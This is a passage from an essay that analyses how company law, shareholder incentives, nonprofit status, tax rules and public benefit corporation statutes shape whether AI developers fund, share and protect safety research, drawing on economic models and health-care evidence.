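By this test, Friedman has a fairly strong case about some basic safety research. If an independent laboratory could develop the $10 million method just as cheaply, shareholders who wanted it could send their dividends there. His case is weaker when the work requires unreleased models, which outsiders often can't get, and weaker still for decisions about sharing results and releasing models. Donors can't publish a result that a company keeps secret, though they might pay another team to rediscover it. They also can't recover every copy of a dangerous model after people have downloaded it, however much they spend.

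Hart and Zingales also doubt that governments can deal with all the remaining harm. Even an efficient legislature would struggle to write some rules, such as one requiring companies to treat workers with dignity. A law requiring companies to do useful exploratory research would have the same problem, because an official could check how much a company had spent but couldn't easily tell whether its researchers were working on the right things.

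They would therefore let shareholders vote on the broad outlines of company policy. This partly answers another of Friedman's worries, that managers will pursue their own interests and call it ethics. As Chicago Booth's *Why Companies Shouldn’t Maximize Only Profits* points out, shareholders who care only about profit can vote such proposals down.

### How a takeover can end a careful policy

Even if most shareholders want a company to give up some profit, the stock market may prevent it. Suppose an AI company has a million shares, each worth $100 as long as it tests its models carefully before release. If it dropped the tests, it could release models sooner and each share would be worth $120. This would add $20 million to the company's value but cause $500 million of expected harm to other people.

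A bidder who cares only about money offers $110 a share to anyone willing to sell. It announces that if it gets more than half of the shares, it will drop the tests and buy out the remaining shareholders at $105. A small shareholder can expect the following for each share:

| | Sells to the bidder | Refuses to sell |
|---|---|---|
| The bid succeeds | $110 | $105 |
| The bid fails | $110, and can buy the share back for $100 | Keeps a share worth $100 |

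Selling pays better in both cases, so a shareholder who cares only about money will sell. A shareholder who also cares about harm to strangers will sell too. Suppose each shareholder minds such harm a tenth as much as a loss of their own. The harm comes to $500 per share, so a shareholder who felt responsible for it would count it as a $50 loss. But a small shareholder might have a one in 10,000 chance of deciding whether the bid succeeds, which reduces the $50 to half a cent. Refusing to sell costs at least $5, so everyone sells, including people who hope the bid will fail.

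Hart and Zingales call the result amoral drift. It can occur without a bid, because directors who see the risk of one may drop the tests themselves to keep their jobs.

Suppose instead that the company stays independent and asks its shareholders to vote on whether to keep the tests. A vote has an effect only if it is decisive, in which case voting for the tests costs the shareholder $20 a share and prevents harm that the shareholder counts as $50. The shareholders therefore vote to keep the tests, although they would have sold to the bidder.

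More generally, let *λ* be the weight that a shareholder gives to harm suffered by others, from 0 for someone who ignores it to 1 for someone who treats it like a personal loss. Let *d* be the total harm, and let *π*₁ and *π*₂ be the company's profits under the careful and careless policies. The shareholder votes for the careful policy if

*λ* > (*π*₂ − *π*₁) / *d*.

Here the right-hand side is 20/500, so anyone who gives the harm a weight of more than 4% will vote for the tests.

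People with good intentions do not launch takeovers in the opposite direction, because a bidder who wanted to reform a careless company would have to pay about $120 a share for shares that would be worth $100 afterwards. Many people might like such a takeover to happen, but each would prefer somebody else to pay for it.

Hart and Zingales acknowledge that American law has weakened the mechanism. Delaware now makes it difficult for a bidder to buy out the remaining shareholders at a much lower price, and poison pills in effect force a bidder to win a vote first. A board can use a pill if it believes in good faith that an offer is below the company's long-term value. But after the craigslist case, a board that admitted the offer was generous and cited only the harm to the public would have a weak defense. Hostile bids have also become rare. More commonly, an activist investor now buys a small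 stake and campaigns for new directors, which requires other shareholders' support. Drift can still continue because many fund managers believe they have a duty to vote for whatever makes the most money, a belief Hart and Zingales consider mistaken.

A shareholder vote may also fail to protect a careful policy when competitors are careless. Hart and Zingales imagine two companies selling the same product. If one adopts a cleaner but more expensive process, it may lose its customers to the other, which then does even more damage. They do not settle what the cleaner company's shareholders should do. Frontier labs often describe their situation this way, and a shareholder who accepted that description could feel fairly justified in voting to drop safety tests.

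*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, argues that the pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic comes more from superstakeholders, the employees and suppliers with a large stake in future profits, than from takeovers. Takeovers are a lesser danger for a lab whose founders or mission guardian control the votes. Voting is also not much use to outside shareholders in a company with a controlling founder. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, owned 13.6% of Meta's equity at the time of the McRitchie case but had a majority of the votes.

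### Would diversified investors want safety research?

Some reformers think selfish investors would support safety research if they owned enough different companies. A pension fund with shares in the whole market would lose money if one company's AI system damaged the others, and would benefit if one company's research protected them.

In the earlier example, the method cost $10 million and was worth $6 million to each of five developers and $50 million to everyone else. Suppose $20 million of that $50 million goes to other listed companies, which suffer fewer cyberattacks. A fund that owns 1% of every listed company, including the developers, bears $0.1 million of the cost and gets $0.5 million of the benefit, so it would want the research done and shared. Someone who owned shares only in the company that paid for the research might not, because that company would spend $10 million and get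 $6 million of the benefit.

James McRitchie, a Meta shareholder, tried to turn this reasoning into a legal duty. He claimed that Meta's directors had pursued profit in ways that harmed the wider economy, and so harmed Meta's own shareholders, most of whom had diversified portfolios. Institutional investors owned 75% of its publicly traded shares. The board had pointed to $5 billion of spending on safety, but McRitchie replied that Meta had spent $44 billion buying back its own shares in 2021 alone.

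Laster dismissed the case. Directors owe their duty to shareholders as investors in that particular company, whatever else those shareholders own. If directors had to serve diversified investors instead, courts would have to judge mergers very differently. Courts treat the price as important, but a diversified fund often owns shares in both the buyer and the target, so what it gains from a high price on one side it loses on the other. Laster also doubted that a small state could impose a duty to diversified investors, because companies that disliked it could incorporate elsewhere. Founders who want directors to serve diversified investors can write that into the company's charter.

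According to the commentary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, boards already choose to accommodate diversified investors. For example, companies avoid buying unrelated businesses because their shareholders can spread their risks more cheaply themselves. So directors could agree if large funds asked for more safety research, but there are several reasons to doubt that the funds would ask for enough.

A fund counts only the harm that reduces the value of its investments. In the example, if the research cost $60 million, the fund would reject it because its companies would gain only $50 million, even though society would gain $80 million. Deaths and injuries among people with no connection to listed companies might hardly affect the fund's returns.

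Diversification also makes investors more willing to take risks with any single company. If a lab risks its survival on an early release and fails, a fund that also owns its rivals may lose very little. This tolerance should disappear when an accident could damage the whole economy, because the fund's other holdings would lose value too. But a fund that also owns chipmakers and data centres has a lot to gain from rapid AI development, and may give those profits more weight than a remote disaster.

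Common ownership can also harm the public directly. Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock, law professors whom Laster cites, point out that an investor who owns every competitor in an industry would benefit if they all produced less and charged more. Less competition among frontier labs might allow more time for testing, but it would also leave customers with worse or more expensive products.

The argument is therefore most convincing for large accidents that would hurt many companies at once, and for research that is cheap compared with the losses it could prevent. Even then, somebody has to persuade the lab, and a fund with a small stake and few votes can't do much if the founders disagree.

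### Do directors have any reason to serve anyone else?

Allowing directors to consider the public's interests may change very little if they have no incentive to do so. Bebchuk and Tallarita (2021) make this objection in *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance*. Stakeholder governance is the idea that company leaders should serve employees, customers and communities as well as shareholders. Bebchuk and Tallarita want companies to treat these groups better, but they argue that leaders have strong incentives not to help them beyond what benefits shareholders.

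Bebchuk and Tallarita's main test case is a 2019 statement by the Business Roundtable, an association of American chief executives. The signatories promised to deliver value to all their stakeholders. Bebchuk and Tallarita found that most had not asked their boards to approve the statement, before or after signing it, which suggests that the signatories did not expect to change much. In a later article, quoted in Stuttaford's *‘Stakeholder Capitalism’ a Sham?*, they looked at almost 100 signatories that had updated their governance guidelines by the end of 2020. Most had reaffirmed principles that put shareholders first, and none of the companies linked directors' pay to the interests of other stakeholders.

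Bebchuk and Tallarita also warn that directors responsible to every group may in practice be accountable to none. A manager could reject a takeover to keep their own job while claiming to protect employees. In AI safety, an executive could similarly cite the public interest to keep embarrassing research secret.

William Savitt and Aneil Kovvali replied in *On the Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (2021). They say business leaders have had to focus too much on share prices and quarterly earnings, which has harmed both their companies and society. They concede that stakeholder governance would not solve every problem, but they think companies need it to keep the public's trust. Savitt has relevant experience as a lawyer at Wachtell Lipton, which advises company boards, but such boards could also benefit from being less answerable to shareholders.

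The two sides largely agree that investors put pressure on directors. Savitt and Kovvali see this as a reason to give directors more freedom, while Bebchuk and Tallarita expect the pressure to determine how directors use that freedom. Bebchuk and Tallarita seem more persuasive on that point, at least for ordinary companies, where shareholders elect the board. Their evidence is less informative about a company whose directors owe their seats to a mission guardian. It also concerns what companies do for stakeholders in general. Directors may be readier to fund safety research than to, say, give up a profitable product, because safety research is relatively cheap for a large developer and has some commercial benefits.

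Bebchuk and Tallarita want laws, regulations and taxes to protect the public, and fear that companies' voluntary promises will delay these measures. Campaigners may put their effort into persuading companies instead of legislators, and politicians may use the promises as an excuse to wait. The same could happen in AI if a lab's stated mission convinced legislators that they did not need to require safety tests.

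## What does nonprofit status change, and what does it cost?

Bebchuk and Tallarita doubted that directors would serve the public while investors could still vote them out. A nonprofit has no investors, and the nondistribution constraint requires it to save any surplus or spend it on its purpose. The constraint limits what people can take out but doesn't make anyone do useful work, and a badly run nonprofit can spend its whole surplus on nice offices and conferences.

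### Hansmann's theory of contract failure

In 1980, the legal scholar Henry Hansmann proposed the leading explanation of why nonprofits exist. He argued that they suit cases of "contract failure", where the people paying can't tell whether they got what they paid for. *Assessing the "Contract Failure" Explanation for Nonprofit Organizations and Their Tax-Exempt Status*, by a critic of the theory, gives the example of famine relief abroad, where the donor never sees the food. A for-profit relief company could deliver half of it and pay the savings to its shareholders. A nonprofit could also deliver half, but its managers would have less reason to, because they couldn't legally keep the savings.

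*Reforming Nonprofit Corporation Law* (Hansmann, 1981) lists three situations of this kind: paying for something that a third party receives, paying for a public good, and buying a complex personal service such as nursing care. Basic safety research fits the first two. It mostly protects people other than its funders. The funders would also benefit from the research even if they gave nothing, so they can't easily tell whether their own money produced more of it.

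Critics have challenged the contract failure theory. Ellman (1982), in *Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations*, argues that it explains why donors want nonprofits but not why customers do. Hwang and Lund (2025), in *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*, point out that nonprofit foundations control the brewer Carlsberg and the furniture company IKEA, although customers can judge beer and furniture for themselves. They also cite Anup Malani and Guy David, who studied whether nonprofits advertise their status and concluded that nonprofit status does not signal quality. The newest challenge, *Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026), argues that nonprofits are not generally more trustworthy, and that it is a mistake to compare what nonprofit and for-profit managers would gain from cheating, because a nonprofit manager might gain less and still find cheating worthwhile.

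Ellman's objection matters little here, because donors pay for much of the research that nobody will buy. The 2026 objection is more serious. Because of it, donors should probably treat nonprofit status as one reason for trust among others, and still look at who runs the organization.

### Glaeser and Shleifer's model

Glaeser and Shleifer (2001) turned Hansmann's idea into a simple model in *Not-for-profit entrepreneurs*. A founder sells something at a price *P* and chooses its quality *q* after being paid. The customer can't prove in court that the quality was poor. Producing quality costs *c*(*q*), and each extra unit costs more than the last. The founder also loses *b*, in reputation or in conscience, for each unit by which quality falls short of a full standard *q*\*.

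The owner of a for-profit company keeps *P* − *c*(*q*) in cash. The owner therefore raises quality only until the next unit would cost more than *b*, which means

*c*′(*q*) = *b*.

The founder of a nonprofit can enjoy the surplus only as perquisites, such as longer holidays or a lighter workload. A dollar of these is worth *d* to the founder, where *d* is less than 1. Cutting quality is now less rewarding, so the founder chooses

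*c*′(*q*) = *b*/*d*.

Because *b*/*d* is larger than *b*, the nonprofit's quality is higher. Buyers expect this and pay more for it. Glaeser and Shleifer write the price as *z* − *m*(*q*\* − *q*), where *z* is what buyers would pay for full quality, *q*\*, and *m* is how much less they pay for each unit of quality below that.

For example, let *c*(*q*) = *q*²/2, with *b* = 4, *d* = 0.5, *q*\* = 10, *z* = 90 and *m* = 8:

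| | For-profit | Nonprofit |
|---|---|---|
| Quality chosen | 4 | 8 |
| Price | 42 | 74 |
| Cost of production | 8 | 32 |
| Surplus | 34 | 42 |
| What the surplus is worth to the founder | 34 | 21 |
| Loss of reputation or peace of mind | 24 | 8 |
| Founder's total | 10 | 13 |

Even a founder who cares only about personal gain would choose the nonprofit here, because the higher price makes up for being unable to take the cash. If buyers cared less about quality, with *m* at 5, the for-profit would be better for the founder, by 28 to 16. It would also be better if the work became much more lucrative. With *m* back at 8 and *z* raised to 120, the for-profit yields 40 and the nonprofit 28. Glaeser and Shleifer conclude that a very profitable firm is unlikely to be a nonprofit, which matters for a research group that discovers it owns a valuable product.

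Donors get a similar assurance. If someone gives an unrestricted $1 million to a for-profit company, the condition *c*′(*q*) = *b* doesn't change, so the owner keeps the money and quality stays the same. In a nonprofit, the founder values each additional perquisite less than the last, so a gift weakens the incentive to save money by cutting quality. Glaeser and Shleifer therefore expect donors to prefer nonprofits even without a tax deduction, and they think the need for donations is probably the most important reason to choose the form.

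The promise is worthless if the founder can collect money as a nonprofit, then convert to a for-profit company and take the money out, so the law has to prevent that. Reputation, competition and certification can also reassure buyers. Diamond sellers, for instance, are ordinary businesses, but they can have their stones graded by the Gemological Institute of America, a nonprofit.

### How hard is safety research to check?

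Outsiders can check some safety research quite well. If a team publishes its code and tests a model that anyone can download, other researchers can rerun the experiment. They can judge the quality of that work better than a family choosing a nursing home can judge the quality of its care.

It is much harder to know what a team didn't do. If a report finds no sign of deception, the model may be honest or the tests may have been weak. The team may have dropped an awkward result, or stopped looking when the money ran low. If the model is unreleased, nobody outside can repeat the work. And if the research concerns future systems, its worth may stay unclear for years. A donor can learn little about any of this by counting papers.

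Work for a frontier lab is different again, because the client may not want high quality. A developer paying for a safety test before a launch would often prefer a clean result. Glaeser and Shleifer's model assumes that buyers want good work but can't verify it, so it doesn't really cover this case. A nonprofit tester's managers can't pocket the fee, which should help, but they may still need next year's contract to pay their staff.

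### When does American law treat research as charitable?

An organisation becomes a nonprofit under state law. Most research nonprofits also want a federal tax exemption under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, which frees their charitable income from tax and lets donors deduct gifts. The federal regulation *26 CFR § 1.501(c)(3)–1* (2019) requires an organisation's founding documents to limit it to exempt purposes. If the documents are too broad, the organisation does not qualify, even if everything it has done was charitable.

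Scientific research can be a tax-exempt purpose. Nonprofit Law Blog's *Starting a Nonprofit* says the work must be scientific, must be research, and must be in the public interest. Interpretability research would presumably meet the first two conditions. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) considers research to be in the public interest if the organisation makes the results, including any patents, available to the public without discrimination (IRS 1971). Research for the government and other research aimed at benefiting the public also qualify. Foundation Group, a company that helps people set up charities, lists examples such as curing a disease or obtaining information that is published for interested readers.

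These rules give a nonprofit a reason to share its findings that doesn't apply to an ordinary company. They probably still let a charity withhold a dangerous result, since it could argue that secrecy benefited the public.

A nonprofit may do research for companies, within limits. In *Rev. Rul. 76-296* (1976), the IRS treated commercially sponsored research as being in the public interest if the organisation published the results promptly. If it withheld them, or delayed publication much longer than was needed to secure patent rights, the work was an unrelated business and the income was taxable. A charity could therefore accept a frontier lab's money to study deception in the lab's models, but the income would be taxable if the contract let the lab withhold the results.

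A more generous rule applies to organisations that mainly do fundamental research and make it freely available. They pay no unrelated business income tax on their research income, whoever the client is (IRS, 1954).

Routine testing puts tax exemption at greater risk than research does. The regulations' definition of scientific research excludes work that companies ordinarily do in their commercial operations, such as inspecting products. In *Rev. Rul. 68-373* (1968), the IRS denied exemption to an organisation that mainly tested drugs for pharmaceutical companies. By analogy, a nonprofit that spent most of its time checking developers' models before release, and reported only to them, might have trouble qualifying. One that designed new tests and published them would have a stronger case.

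Charities also can't serve private interests. They may pay people reasonable wages for their work, but no part of their net earnings may go to insiders. Under the regulations, an organisation doesn't qualify as scientific if it works only for the companies that created it, unless those creators are charities themselves. In the earlier example, five developers each put $2 million into joint research. Their laboratory could be a nonprofit, but it couldn't claim exemption as a scientific charity if it served only those five developers.

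Selling information can also jeopardize a nonprofit's tax exemption. In *American Institute for Economic Research v. United States* (1962), the U.S. Court of Claims denied exemption to an organization that did economic research and published investment material. Its charter mentioned advancing the welfare of the American people, but the judges found that selling two of its publications was a business carried on for gain. A safety institute that relied on subscriptions to a risk newsletter for investors for its income could face the same objection.

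### Who enforces the promise?

The IRS can revoke a charity's tax exemption, but enforcement otherwise falls mainly to the state attorney general, who acts for the public. Ordinary citizens usually can't sue a charity for neglecting its mission, nor can most donors unless they attached enforceable conditions to their gifts. An attorney general with a small charities office is unlikely to question a research institute's choice of projects and would have difficulty judging it.

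Attorneys general do pay attention when large assets change hands. Many states require official approval before a nonprofit hospital can become a for-profit company. *Corporate Behavior When Running the Firm for Stakeholders* (Herpfer, Lin and Maturana, 2024) indexes these laws from 1990 to 2020 and finds that hospitals were substantially less likely to convert in states with higher legal hurdles. So the law can make the founder's commitment fairly credible, at least against conversion, the most obvious way of breaking it.

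State intervention can also protect the wrong interests, since an elected official may care more about local jobs than about a charity's stated purpose. When the charitable trust that controls Hershey wanted to sell its stake in the chocolate company, Pennsylvania blocked the sale. Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff, whose study Hwang and Lund cite, argue that this left the trust undiversified and reduced social welfare.

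English law is stricter about sharing research and slightly more open to lawsuits against charities. In *McGovern v Attorney General*, a case from the early 1980s about a trust connected with Amnesty International, the High Court said that a research trust is ordinarily charitable only if its subject is useful and it intends to pass on what it learns. The Charity Commission, the specialist regulator for England and Wales, can investigate a charity and remove its trustees. Members of the public can take a charity to court only if they have a sufficient interest in it and the Commission or a judge gives permission.

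### Evidence from nursing homes and hospitals

Nobody has run a good comparison of nonprofit and for-profit AI safety research. The best evidence on how owners behave when quality is hard to observe comes from health care, because nonprofits and for-profits compete there and researchers can measure patient deaths.

*Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2021) studied American nursing homes bought by private equity firms, which buy companies largely with borrowed money and usually aim to sell them within a few years. The study covered 4.2 million short-stay patients and 1,674 homes bought in 128 deals. It compared the change at each home after its purchase with the change at other homes over the same period.

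By this simple method, deaths during the stay or within the next 90 days rose by 0.3 percentage points, or about 2%. But the homes had also started admitting healthier patients, which would hide some of the harm. To correct for this, Gupta and colleagues used the fact that people tend to choose a nearby home. Living close to a home that private equity had bought makes a patient more likely to go there, and appears unrelated to how ill the patient is. With this correction, the estimated increase in mortality was 11%.

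Other changes at the homes make the result easier to believe. Nursing assistants, who do most of the daily care, worked 3% fewer hours per patient-day, and interest payments rose by more than 200%. The effects varied, and some patients seem to have done slightly better. The study also couldn't fully rule out that the buyers had picked homes that were different to begin with.

Gupta and colleagues excluded nonprofit homes because nonprofits may have aims other than profit. The study therefore compares strong profit incentives with ordinary ones. It supports Glaeser and Shleifer's claim that stronger incentives can damage quality that customers can't see, but it doesn't measure the benefit of being a nonprofit.

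A comparison that does involve nonprofits found little difference. The Incidental Economist's *What happens when hospitals flip to for-profit status?* describes a 2014 study by Karen Joynt, John Orav and Ashish Jha of 237 hospitals that became for-profit. The study compared them with 631 matched controls, according to HealthDay's *Hospital Conversion to For-Profit Status Ups Financial Margins* (2014). The converted hospitals' profit margins rose by 2.2%, against 0.4% for the controls. Death rates and other measures of quality didn't meaningfully change, and neither did the share of poor or disabled patients. Jha told the Harvard Gazette, in *Hospitals converting to for-profit status show better financial health* (2014), that focusing on ownership was "a distraction" for anyone who wanted better care.

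However, Joynt and colleagues had no reliable measure of the free care that hospitals gave to people who couldn't pay. Herpfer and colleagues looked more closely at unprofitable services. Of the 5,064 hospitals in their sample, 509 converted. Weak hospitals are more likely to convert, so in a plain before-and-after comparison, an existing decline might look like an effect of conversion. Herpfer and colleagues used the state conversion laws to separate the effect of conversion from the existing decline.

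They found that converted hospitals spent less on emergency rooms, treated fewer patients on Medicaid (the public insurance programme for people on low incomes), cut social work and did more profitable surgery. Emergency rooms at nearby nonprofit hospitals got busier. Patients became less satisfied, and the converted hospitals were no more profitable overall, because they paid more tax and received less public support.

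The two studies can largely be reconciled. A typical patient with ordinary insurance may get much the same treatment under either form of ownership, while services that lose money do worse under for-profit ownership. Basic safety research is more like the emergency room, which tends to lose money, than like profitable surgery. If the parallel holds, a research group that became a for-profit company could keep producing careful work but gradually abandon projects that nobody would pay for.

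Other comparisons mostly favour nonprofits, but they have weaker designs. *Does Ownership Matter?*, an overview of systematic reviews, reports that the risk of death is 2% higher in for-profit hospitals and 9% higher in for-profit dialysis centres. *Patient Outcomes and Nurse Understaffing in For-Profit Hospitals* (McHugh, Lasater and colleagues, 2026) compares 143 for-profit hospitals with 798 nonprofit ones. Deaths within 30 days were 0.48 percentage points higher among surgical patients and 1.13 points higher among medical patients at the for-profits. All of these studies are observational, so the facilities may differ in ways that researchers couldn't adjust for. Choice of location also matters. *Limiting For-Profit Provision in Nursing Home Markets* (Cho and Zhu, 2025) reports that nonprofit nursing homes use higher-quality inputs but tend to serve wealthier people.

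Evidence from hospitals may not apply well to research groups. Hospitals live mainly on fees, whereas a basic research group may depend on gifts. Deaths are easy to count, but there is no similar measure of whether a research programme asked the right questions. Herpfer and colleagues also attribute much of the good behaviour of nonprofit hospitals to the tax code, because the services hospitals cut after converting were ones they had needed to provide to stay tax-exempt. The rules for scientific charities are vaguer. They encourage publication but don't require anyone to study the least profitable problems.

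### No shares to sell

Nonprofits cannot sell shares, which can be a serious handicap. According to Herpfer and colleagues, nonprofit hospitals often convert to for-profit status after years of weak finances have left them unable to pay for crucial investments, usually as a last resort to avoid closing. An organisation that wants to train frontier models faces the same problem on a much larger scale, as OpenAI found.

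Most basic safety research is far cheaper than that. A group that studies other people's models needs researchers and some computing power. Selling shares wouldn't help it much, because it would struggle to show investors where profits would come from. The lack of equity is a decisive objection to nonprofit status only when the research needs its own frontier model.

A nonprofit can also own a company. Hwang and Lund cite estimates that foundations that own companies account for more than 70% of Denmark's stock market value and roughly half of its research and development. They also cite Steen Thomsen and Hansmann, who found that companies owned by foundations perform about as well as those owned by investors. Denmark developed this system over a long time under its own laws, so an American lab couldn't simply copy it. But it shows that nonprofit control is compatible with heavy spending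 on research.

Nonprofits may also last longer. Hwang and Lund report that about 0.9% of for-profit hospitals close each year, and that the rate is 0.7 percentage points lower for nonprofits. That stability is useful for research that may take decades to produce results.

### Weaker pay

A nonprofit can pay a competitive salary, but it can't give its researchers shares that might make them rich, so it will lose some good people to frontier labs that do.

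Some researchers will accept less money for more freedom, as Stern found with biologists. Glaeser and Shleifer argue that employees may also invest more in skills useful only to their employer if the employer has less reason to cut their wages later. Working conditions can also be better at nonprofits. In McHugh and colleagues' survey, 19% of nurses at nonprofit hospitals intended to leave within a year, against 32% at for-profit hospitals. That may reflect staffing levels more than legal form, and a rich AI lab can presumably afford good working conditions too.

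Having no shares to offer also has a benefit. Researchers at a nonprofit can't become superstakeholders of the kind described in *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, so they don't lose a fortune if their findings delay a product. For independent testing, this may matter more than hiring a few more top researchers.

### A few powerful donors

Many nonprofits have come to rely less on donations. Private contributions covered 53.5% of American nonprofits' operating costs in 1964 and only 23.6% in 1993, according to figures Glaeser and Shleifer cite. Basic safety research has few customers, so groups that do it can't easily make the same shift. A group with one or two large funders may avoid topics those funders dislike, and may have to close if they lose interest.

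Dependence on a government has similar risks. Harvard and Yale got most of their funding from state governments until the early nineteenth century, when the states cut them off for refusing to follow the prevailing religious opinion. Both then turned to private donors.

Having several funders and a reserve would help a research group defy its main donor, but saving that much may make it harder to attract new ones. In Glaeser and Shleifer's model, each dollar a nonprofit gets from other sources reduces donations by a dollar, because donors think their money will make less difference to a rich organisation. City Year, a youth service charity, had great difficulty raising private money at first, evidently because it already had substantial public funds.

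Large donors can also do some good, because they have a reason to check that the staff aren't spending the money on themselves. Glaeser and Shleifer note that nonprofits often put donors on their boards for this purpose. A donor who understands AI research may judge it better than a diversified shareholder would, though this is less reassuring if the donor also has money in a frontier lab.

### Boards that answer to no one

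*The Governance of Not-For-Profit Firms* (Glaeser, 2002) argues that nonprofits have no equivalent of the powerful shareholders and takeover threats that discipline managers in ordinary companies. The main check on their managers is a board that rarely answers to anyone outside the organization. Glaeser expects many nonprofits to come to resemble workers' cooperatives, run for the benefit of their most important staff. He found signs of this in hospitals, museums, universities and churches.

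The important staff in a safety institute would be the researchers, who might choose problems that lead to interesting papers over dull but necessary work, such as keeping a public test up to date. A nonprofit has no investors to object, and an attorney general would be unlikely to notice.

Glaeser also found that all four sectors carried out their basic missions reasonably well, which he attributed to competition. Research groups compete for grants, staff and attention, though the competition is weak if one funder dominates the field. Hwang and Lund think a clear purpose can partly replace shareholders, because it gives managers a goal, motivates employees and gives outsiders a standard to hold them to. That seems most plausible for a narrow purpose, because it is much easier to tell whether an institute has published tests for dangerous biological abilities than whether it has "benefited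 humanity".

A nonprofit has no shares for a bidder to buy, which also protects the board from takeovers and the amoral drift they cause. The board can keep funding unprofitable research for as long as it has the money and the will. But it controls only its own institute, so it can't stop a company from ignoring the findings.

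## What does a public benefit corporation add?

A public benefit corporation (PBC) can raise money by selling shares, which a nonprofit can't do. Its directors can also openly give up some profit for a public purpose, whereas directors of an ordinary corporation need a business reason to help outsiders. But the law doesn't specify how much profit to give up, and investors normally still elect the board. The form therefore helps directors pay for safety research if they already want to, but gives them little reason to want to.

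### What the Delaware statute requires

Section 362 of the Delaware Code requires a PBC's charter to name at least one specific public benefit. The benefit can be almost any good effect on people other than shareholders, including a scientific or technological one, or a reduction in harm. A company could name something as narrow as publishing methods for detecting deception in AI systems.

Frontier labs have chosen much broader purposes. In its 2021 charter, which the software blogger Willison (2026) quotes, Anthropic promised to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement". Later versions refer to humanity's long-term benefit instead. Neither wording mentions research or publication, and a board could cite either to justify releasing a model quickly or holding it back.

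Section 365 requires directors to balance shareholders' returns, the stated benefit and the interests of people the company affects, but it doesn't rank or weight them. For the safety method that costs $10 million and returns $8 million to a developer that publishes it, a PBC's board could accept the $2 million loss and give its real reason, which would be risky for an ordinary board. The PBC's board could also reject the project to buy more chips instead.

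Both decisions would almost certainly survive a lawsuit. A director meets the balancing duty if the decision is informed, free of conflicts of interest, and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". In *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations*, Dammann (2024) considers this protection very similar to the business judgment rule.

A duty to balance is also weaker than a duty to put the mission first. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that campaigned against OpenAI's restructuring plans, pointed out that a PBC's directors have no primary duty to the mission unless the charter adds one. Becoming a PBC loosens the directors' duty to shareholders in an ordinary company, but it could loosen their duty to the mission in a company that already had to put its mission first, as OpenAI's commercial arm did under its operating agreement.

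At least every two years, a PBC must also send its shareholders a statement on how it has promoted the stated benefit and the interests of those it affects. Under section 366, the statement must include the board's objectives, the standards it uses to measure progress, facts based on those standards, and an assessment of how well the company did. The board therefore assesses the company against objectives and standards it chose itself. Experts interviewed in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) raised a similar concern about how much leeway Anthropic has to measure its own benefit to society.

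The company doesn't have to publish the statement or hire an outside assessor, although its charter can require both. A lab could report how many safety papers it had published without mentioning the ones it had kept secret. The law would do more to promote research sharing if it required companies to publicly list the major safety studies they had finished and give a reason for each one they withheld.

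### Who can sue?

Shareholders who sue over the balancing duty must meet the threshold in section 367, which is 2% of the shares or, for a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. If the company has *N* shares at a price of *p* dollars, the number they need is the smaller of

0.02*N* and 2,000,000/*p*.

For any listed company worth more than $100 million, the $2 million threshold is lower than the 2% threshold, which can make a lawsuit far easier to bring. At $83 a share, $2 million is about 24,100 shares, while 2% of a company with a billion shares is 20 million. Small investors can also combine their holdings, so 241 people with 100 shares each would meet the dollar threshold.

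Shareholders of a private company can qualify to sue only by meeting the 2% threshold. *What Is a Public Benefit Corporation?* (Whitfield, 2026) reports that investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026. At that valuation, a 2% stake would have been worth about $19 billion. Going public therefore allows many more shareholders to sue.

The intended beneficiaries can't sue to enforce a PBC's promises to them. In Dammann's example, a PBC's charter promises to support economic development in a particular city, but the city can't sue if the company ignores that promise. Likewise, people at risk from an AI-assisted attack couldn't enforce a lab's promise to prevent one. Someone injured by a product could still sue under other laws, but usually after the harm had happened.

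Buying shares may not help campaigners much. Section 367 keeps the usual conditions for derivative suits, in which a shareholder sues on the company's behalf. For example, the shareholder must already have owned shares when the board made the disputed decision. A group that bought 24,100 shares after learning that a safety programme had been cancelled would probably be too late to sue.

Shareholders who sue may also have little to win. They often haven't lost any money when a company neglects its public benefit. Directors without a conflict of interest don't breach their duty of loyalty by failing to meet the balancing requirement, unless the charter says they do, so the usual clauses that spare directors from paying damages still protect them. Under section 365, owning shares in the company doesn't by itself count as a conflict, which means a director could hold a large amount of stock,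 vote to cut safety research and still keep this protection.

### How a company can drop the status

When Delaware created the form in 2013, an ordinary corporation needed the approval of 90% of its shares to become a PBC. The state lowered this to two-thirds in 2015 and to a simple majority in 2020. The Delaware General Assembly's original act also let shareholders who objected to a conversion ask for the fair value of their shares in cash, a protection called appraisal rights. The special rules on votes and appraisal were still in section 363 of the 2017 Delaware Code but are not in the current version.

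The 2020 amendments made it easier to convert, especially for listed companies, according to the Grunin Center's *The State of Social Enterprise and the Law* (2025). Ten PBCs went public in 2021, compared with four in the previous four years combined. The reform probably helped, but 2021 was also a boom year in which 1,035 American companies went public. In 2023, 154 did, and one new PBC listed.

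A company can now drop public benefit status as easily as it can adopt it. Either change requires the board to propose a charter amendment and the holders of a majority of the voting shares to approve it. The company can change its stated benefit in the same way. The board's role is a weak safeguard, because shareholders who want a change can usually replace directors who refuse to propose it.

PBC status therefore wouldn't protect the careful AI company in the earlier takeover example. A bidder who bought most of the shares could elect new directors and vote to end the status. The bidder might not need to end it, since the new directors could keep the status and strike a balance that heavily favoured profit. Dammann expects a PBC that gives up a lot of profit to become an obvious target for this kind of bid.

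A charter can require a larger majority to drop public benefit status or change the stated benefit. With a two-thirds rule, holders of just over a third of the votes could block either change. The rule protects the charter's wording, but new directors could still neglect the purpose. It would also make a badly written purpose harder to correct.

### B Corps and community interest companies

People often confuse PBCs with certified B Corps. A PBC is a legal form, whereas "B Corp" is a private label from B Lab, a nonprofit that assesses how companies treat workers, communities and the environment. An ordinary company can earn the label, and a PBC doesn't need it. The insurer Lemonade is both a PBC and a certified B Corp. Certification involves an outside check, which the Delaware statute doesn't require. But certification covers the company's record at the time and can't bind a future board.

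Britain has a much stricter form, the community interest company. A regulator must be satisfied that the company's activities will benefit the community, and the company files a public report every year. An asset lock prevents it from giving its assets away to owners or selling them below their value, except to another body with the same kind of lock. It can pay dividends to any shareholders, but normally no more than 35% of its distributable profits.

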